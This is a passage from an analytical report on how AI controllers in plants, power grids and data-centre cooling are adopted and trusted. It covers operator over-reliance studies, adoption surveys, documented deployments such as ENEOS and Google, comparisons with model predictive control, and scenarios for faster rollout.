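The closest test of over-reliance, in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), had airline pilots choose an airport to land at. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover. Six of the eight pilots who saw a plain recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with one of eight without AI. With two other versions of the AI support, four of eight and three of eight did so. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result shows that professionals can over-rely on AI too.

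Experience seems to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find over-reliance used online workers, who had no stake in the result and little reason to check the AI's advice. Plant operators have a stake, but checking takes effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, and they corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work.

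Operators can therefore distrust a controller that works well, yet accept a bad recommendation. Boder has seen operators switch APC off simply because they prefer to run the unit themselves. But the operators in these studies also had little evidence to justify more trust. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy" and says that developers still need ways to measure its uncertainty and reliability.

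### Measures meant to build trust

Suppliers often begin with a long advisory period, in which the AI makes suggestions and operators decide whether to follow them. Google and Yokogawa both did this, but neither has published a comparison with a site that skipped this stage. If the AI makes no dangerous suggestions in six months, the true rate could still be as high as about one every two months (the 95% upper bound for failure-free operation, 3 divided by 182 days). Because operators reject bad suggestions, the advisory period also doesn't test how the AI would handle the results of its own mistakes.

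Narrow limits protect the plant at first, but if they never widen, the AI ends up like the refinery's optimiser. An owner can agree in advance what track record the AI needs before its limits widen. Zhan and colleagues extended their controller to more cooling units in stages, but they didn't measure whether this increased the operators' trust.

Researchers have tested explanations more thoroughly, though mostly outside control rooms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. So an explanation that points to two sensor readings should help an operator more than a fluent paragraph. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public made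 their own identification before seeing the AI's, and switched to a wrong answer in fewer than one in ten cases. This method takes time, and it can't work with a controller that acts every minute without approval.

The available time also limits how much explanation an operator can use. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos observed operators at TenneT for *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026). They found that forecasts become more certain as an overload approaches, but operators have less time to act. Operators can compare several plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead, but they need one plan quickly during an unexpected outage. The researchers designed a single interface in which operators and AI work together differently in each situation, but they haven't yet tested whether this improves decisions.

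Practising manual operation directly addresses the loss of skill, but it is expensive. Some plants turn APC off for a week at a time. Alternating weeks with and without a controller that saves €1 million a year would cost €500,000 a year. Strobhar suggests that an hour of manual operation per shift might be enough, which would cost about €83,000 a year with 12-hour shifts, but he had no data on whether it works. In 2023 his centre planned to test simulators, short lessons and better displays as cheaper alternatives.

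Operators need an immediate off switch to take over from the AI, but no study described here tested whether having one makes them more willing to leave the AI on. The calls at Yokkaichi suggest that operators also need to know that their managers will support them if they use it. If operators record their reason each time they switch the AI off, engineers can compare those reasons with the controller's prediction errors. If operators mostly switch it off around large errors, and do so less often after repairs, that would be evidence of sound judgement. If some shifts keep switching off a controller that is working well, the cause is more likely to be habit, poor training or fear of blame.

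## How fast AI control has spread

Nobody has a reliable count of AI controllers in plants and grids. Most surveys count a controller as AI use even if it only gives advice or operators usually leave it off, and few sources record whether the AI may change anything without approval. Suppliers also announce new projects more readily than they report the outcomes of earlier ones. The published cases suggest that a single site can go from a first project to routine AI control in two to three years, but few industrial sites are known to have done it.

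### What the surveys count

Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to Anthropic (2025). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the Federal Reserve (2026) puts adoption at about 18% by the end of that year. The bureau considered the new wording different enough to need a new time series, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The near doubling from 9.7% to about 18% is mostly due to the changed question.

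Growth since then has been slower. Just over 21% of businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed.

Neither version of the question covers what the AI is allowed to do, so a refinery that uses a chatbot to write brochures counts the same as one that uses AI to control valves. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, describe a more detailed Census supplement that covers 15 business functions, including finance, marketing, and research and development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the results, found that 57% of businesses with AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales. AI use in manufacturing is below the national average even on the wider definition, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show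 Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

The same study found that the 18% of businesses using AI accounted for 32% of employment, which means they were larger than average. Large companies own most large plants, so the share of businesses using AI probably understates the share of plants whose owners use some AI. Neither figure shows whether the plants themselves use AI.

European figures measure factory use slightly more directly. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, a summary of official statistics, reports that 26.2% of manufacturers with AI used it for production processes in 2024, slightly fewer than used it for marketing and sales. If 15% of manufacturers had AI, for example, about 4% would have it in production. That 4% would include uses other than control,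 such as cameras that inspect products and software that predicts breakdowns. The OECD calls AI adoption in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented", and its review of the EU concentrates on maintenance, quality checks and supply chains rather than control.

The SANS survey of industrial AI comes closest to measuring the AI's authority, because it asked whether the AI could write to control systems. But permission to write can cover anything from changing a text label on a screen to sending a command to a valve, and the results describe only the respondents' own deployments.

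### A rule for counting

A count of AI control should include an installation only if the AI changes set points or equipment without approval, and has done so for at least a year. A year takes in a winter and a summer, and usually outlasts the period when the supplier's engineers are watching closely. The count should also allow for how much of the site the AI controls and how often it is on. Across N sites, the average share under AI control is

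A = (1/N) Σ sᵢ fᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of site i's controlled equipment that the AI can change without approval, and fᵢ is the share of running time for which it is on.

Suppose ten plants all use AI. In six, the AI gives advice; in two, it acts after approval; and in two, it acts on its own within set limits. Of the last two plants, one lets the AI set 2 of its 200 valves 95% of the time, and the other lets it run half of the equipment 80% of the time. A survey would show 100% adoption, but only 20% of the plants have AI control, and the average share of equipment under AI control, averaged over time, is about 4%.

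Counting valves is a crude measure because two difficult valves can matter more than fifty easy ones. Weighting equipment by its energy use or the value of what passes through it would be better, but owners rarely publish either figure.

### Cases in other industries

Learned models were controlling equipment long before Google used them in its data centres. In the 1990s, the US utility Southern Company, the British generator PowerGen and the Electric Power Research Institute helped develop GNOCIS, a system for coal-fired boilers. A neural network learned how air and fuel settings affected efficiency and nitrogen oxide emissions, and an optimiser used it to search for better settings. The power station could show these settings to operators or send them straight to the control system. One of the first installations was at Plant Hammond in Georgia, which closed in 2019.

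Some chemical plants also used neural networks inside predictive controllers in the 1990s. One such product, from Pavilion Technologies, was used mainly in polymer production, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). The survey counted fewer than 100 applications of all nonlinear predictive controllers, with or without neural networks. Imubit, a Houston company, now sells neural-network controllers that refineries can run in closed loop, though most public information about their performance comes from Imubit and its customers.

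Dutch water companies have used software that learns the daily pattern of demand and automatically sets the flow from treatment plants. Only the demand forecast is learned, and conventional logic then chooses the flow. This is a borderline case. It qualifies under the counting rule because no one approves each change, but the AI has much less influence than it does over the Yokkaichi valves.

Announcements of AI control can be hard to classify. Around 2020, the Mexican cement maker Cemex and the US company Petuum described an AI "autopilot" that could steer equipment such as kilns under supervision. An operator may have only watched the AI, or may have had to approve each change. Only the first would be closed-loop control, so the announcement alone isn't enough to include the project.

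AI control has spread furthest in commercial buildings, measured by number of sites. BrainBox AI, a Canadian company, sends new settings to heating and cooling equipment every few minutes, and by late 2024 it reported a total of about 4,000 buildings. Trane, the supplier in the trials by Luo and colleagues, then bought the company. BrainBox's figure doesn't show how much of each building the AI controlled or how often it was on, but it is far larger than any published figure for industrial plants.

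### The published record

This table lists the better-documented cases in the order in which the AI began to act.

| Installation | AI began to act | What it controlled | Latest published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNOCIS at Plant Hammond | 1990s | Air and fuel settings on a boiler | Plant closed in 2019 |
| Google | By late 2017 | Cooling plants at several data centres | Live and expanding in 2018 |
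| Meta | 2021 | Airflow set point in one pilot region | Extending to more sites in 2024 |
| Luo and colleagues | By 2022 | Chiller plants at two sites | Three-month trial at each |
| ENEOS Materials | January 2022 | Two valves on one column | Routine use in September 2026 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2024 | Fans and valves in two server rooms | More than 2,000 hours of experiments |
| Aramco's Fadhili plant | By October 2025 | Core of the acid gas removal unit | Initial results in October 2025 |

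ENEOS and Meta clearly pass the one-year test. Google probably does, but it hasn't recently said how much of its cooling the AI controls. Fadhili had been under AI control for at least a year by late 2026 if the agents stayed on after the announcement, but no later source confirms that they did.

The best-documented industrial case, at ENEOS, still involves only two valves.

#### How long each step took

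Google announced its advisory system in July 2016 and direct control in August 2018, 25 months later. By the second announcement, Google already had nine months of results from direct control, so the AI was acting by about November 2017, 16 months after the first announcement. But operators had also been receiving advice before July 2016. The usual figure of two years is the time between the two blog posts, but it is also a reasonable estimate of the lag between advice and direct control.

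The dates are clearer for ENEOS, which began its project in August 2020. Building the simulator, training the controller and reviewing it took roughly 11 months, and the advisory period took another six. The AI took over the valves in January 2022, 17 months after the project began. The 35-day run, a maintenance shutdown, almost a year of further testing and the decision to adopt took another 14 months. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, 31 months after the start.

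Meta took longer to expand its use of AI control than either company took to start using it. Its AI was acting in the pilot region in 2021, and in 2024 Meta was still extending the method to its other existing data centres.

The gap between one customer and the next can be just as long. Yokogawa announced the Fadhili installation in October 2025, 31 months after ENEOS formally adopted the same method. This is only one example, and work at Fadhili must have begun before the announcement, but it suggests that vendors gain reference customers for a new kind of controller slowly.

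### Projects that ended, and those nobody hears about

Microsoft's Project Bonsai was one of the largest attempts to sell reinforcement learning to industry. It let engineers with little knowledge of machine learning train a controller in a simulator. PepsiCo used it to develop a controller for the machines that make Cheetos corn snacks. Microsoft bought the start-up behind Bonsai in 2018, opened a public preview in 2020 and closed the project in 2023.

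Microsoft was cutting jobs across the company at the time, so the closure doesn't prove that the controllers worked badly. But it did expose a risk for customers, because plants often run for decades and an owner whose supplier withdraws has to find another way to retrain the controller or go back to conventional control. That is a reason to choose a supplier with a long record in plant automation, though few such suppliers have sold learned controllers for long.

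Other plans ended before AI controlled anything. DeepMind and National Grid discussed using AI to balance supply and demand in Britain. The talks became public in 2017 and had ended without a deal by 2019.

Most failed trials never become public at all, because neither the supplier nor the customer gains from an announcement. If a share s of trials succeed, and companies publicise a share a of the successes and b of the failures, the success rate in the public record is

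s a / [ s a + (1 − s) b ]

If only 25% of trials led to lasting use, and companies publicised 90% of the successes but 20% of the failures, 60% of the publicised trials would be successes. The lags at Google and ENEOS have the same bias, because a project that never reaches closed-loop control has no lag to measure. A project that starts today will probably take at least as long as ENEOS's did to reach closed-loop control, and it may never get there.

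Academic work has a different bias, towards methods that have never run real equipment. Ullah and colleagues cite a review of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling in buildings, in which fewer than a quarter of the studies applied it in a real building. Growth in the number of papers is therefore weak evidence that use is growing.

### From pilot to rollout at utilities

The best-known figures on delay come from National Grid Partners, the venture-capital arm of the utility National Grid. In its 2026 survey, 84% of organisations needed over a year to get from a pilot to full rollout, up from 78% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. The question was about all innovation projects, so the figures cover anything a utility might pilot, including billing software and drones for inspecting lines.

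| Survey | Respondents | Over a year from pilot to full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 219 leaders at US utilities | 66% |
| 2025 | 166 leaders at "global" utilities | 78% |
| 2026 | 134 innovation leaders at US utilities | 84% |

The trend is less certain than it looks. If the respondents were random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two years would be

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

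or about 9 percentage points for either comparison with 2026. The rise of 6 points since 2025 could be chance, while the rise of 18 points since 2024 is too large for that. But these were online surveys, not random samples, and the 2025 group wasn't limited to US utilities.

The 2024 figure is also hard to trace. It isn't in the original report from National Grid Partners, which gives 63% who said rolling out innovation projects usually takes one to two years, and a median of "about a year" from pilot to rollout. The 66% may be the 63% plus a few people who reported longer times. Another comparison between years is inconsistent. National Grid Partners' *NGP Innovation* (2025) reported that 42% of utility leaders worked with start-ups, but the 2026 release gives 28% for the same year.

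Utilities that attempt more projects, or harder ones, could roll each out more slowly and still finish more of them. In the 2025 survey, 32% of innovation projects reached implementation, up from 24% a year earlier. Respondents in 2026 blamed a lack of staff with AI skills and the industry's cautious culture, and 87% said rules on what utilities may charge customers were limiting the return on innovation.

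Poorly planned pilot projects cause some of the delay. Utility Dive reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found many utility pilots redundant, inconclusive and without a clear path to wider use. If a utility runs a six-month test without specifying what result would justify a rollout, it can end up running another test.

Some projects have moved faster. The Arizona utility Salt River Project took part in a demonstration of Emerald AI's software, which lowers a data centre's power use when the grid is short of supply. The companies involved soon announced a larger deployment in another region. In a British pilot in December 2025, the software cut power use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated grid strain, according to National Grid Partners, an investor in Emerald AI. The software protects the most critical computing work and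 cuts the rest, so the worst likely result is a delayed job. This avoids much of the difficulty of controlling a grid or a chemical plant.

### What regulators don't know

Utility regulators have more power than survey companies to find out how utilities use AI, and regulators in two US states have begun to ask. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, or by about November 16, and to disclose their policies for managing it. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the utilities must file updates twice a year, and that the commission will use them to decide what further rules it needs.

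The order shows that the commission, which regulates these companies' prices and safety, had no complete list of their AI systems. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes uses including predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation, handling customer service and finding spare capacity for large new customers. None of these is closed-loop control of the grid, but companies and regulators chose which uses to mention, so this doesn't show that such control is absent.

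The inventories could still fail to show how far AI control has spread. The commission defines an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That covers both a demand forecast and a controller that opens switches, and the quoted definition doesn't require the system to learn. Read literally, it could include automatic generation control, which utilities have used for decades. If one utility lists such systems and another doesn't, their totals won't be comparable. A column showing what each system may do without approval would be more useful than a total.

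In October 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's utility regulator to investigate utilities' use of AI. Their statement appears in Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. They say the extent of AI use in the state's utilities is "unclear", and they want utilities to report each system's objectives and level of human oversight, including for systems used to operate grids, power plants and water treatment.

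The harm they cite comes from forecasts. They say recent wildfires in California grew to ten times the size a utility's AI had predicted. A person can act on a bad forecast, so AI can affect the grid without controlling any of it. But the oversight question is the important one for measuring the spread of AI control, and a petition doesn't oblige the regulator to ask it.

### How long model predictive control took

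Model predictive control (MPC) is the best historical comparison for AI control, because it also acts without approval, needs a model of each plant and saves money by running the plant closer to its limits. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers at Shell first applied an early form of it in 1973. By the end of 1999, suppliers reported more than 4,500 applications, mostly in refining and petrochemicals.

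The number of applications grew from one to 4,500 in 26 years, doubling about every two years on average. Growth had slowed by the end of that period. An earlier edition of the survey, published in 1997, counted about 2,200 applications, so the last doubling took several years. These figures come from suppliers and count installations. Operators have since switched off or tightly restricted many such controllers, so less MPC was in effective use than the figures suggest.

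At the same average pace, a technology with one installation in 2018 would have about 13 in 2026 and would reach 4,500 in 2044. The published industrial cases of AI control are consistent with a total that small, though unpublished ones could make the true figure much higher. BrainBox's 4,000 buildings don't fit the comparison because office buildings have similar equipment and a mistake usually does little harm, so a supplier can repeat an installation far more easily than on a distillation column.

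MPC also spread unevenly, becoming standard in many refineries while other industries mostly kept simpler methods. RTE, the French grid operator, had only three MPC-based zone controllers at the end of 2022, almost 50 years after Shell first used MPC. Those controllers don't learn, so distrust of AI doesn't explain the delay.

Computers became thousands of times faster during those decades, so computing time was no longer much of an obstacle to MPC. But engineers still had to move valves on a running plant, wait for the response and fit a model to it, and someone had to maintain the controller afterwards.

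### Would better AI speed this up?

AI can already write much of the code for a simulator, search old records for faulty sensors and test many versions of a reward function, which shortens the time engineers need to build a controller. It can also draft safety documents and test cases, but a certified engineer still has to check them. Plants still have to wait for winter to test a controller in winter conditions, and they may have to wait for a maintenance shutdown to connect new equipment.

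The ENEOS project shows how much the difference matters. Its building stage took about 11 months and everything after that took 20. If building takes 1/k as long, the total in months is

T = 20 + 11/k

If building took no time, the other stages would still take 20 months, so better AI that sped up only building could shorten the total by at most about a third.

**In scenario 1, only the building stage gets faster.** AI makes it five times as fast, cutting it from 11 months to about two. The advisory period still takes six months, and the trial and decision together still take 14, so the total falls from 31 months to 22.

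**In scenario 2, the checks get shorter too.** Building takes two months. Owners accept a three-month advice stage because records from similar plants supply the rest of the evidence. The trial and decision take seven months, long enough to include the coldest and hottest parts of the year. The total falls to 12 months.

The effect on spread depends on whether owners wait for each other. Suppose, for illustration, that ten plants have AI control today, and that every plant with it persuades one more owner to begin in each round of projects. The number of plants with AI control then doubles each time a round finishes.

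| Case | Months per project | Rounds finished in ten years | Plants with AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS pace | 31 | 3 | 80 |
| Scenario 1 | 22 | 5 | 320 |
| Scenario 2 | 12 | 10 | 10,240 |

Shorter checks matter so much here because every owner waits for someone else's results. If owners started at the same time, the number of projects would be limited by how many engineers can build controllers, and faster building alone would allow many more. The 31 months between adoption at ENEOS and the announcement at Fadhili are slight evidence that owners do wait.

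The utility surveys favour Scenario 1. AI improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of organisations that needed more than a year for a rollout appears to have risen. The surveys cover every kind of project and may miss a few fast ones, but they show no sign so far that better models have shortened the slow steps. Scenario 2 is more plausible for cooling plants and commercial buildings, where sites are similar and the old controls can take over immediately. The owner of a chemical plant would first have to show that another site's record applies to its own equipment, and competitors hold most of the records it would need.
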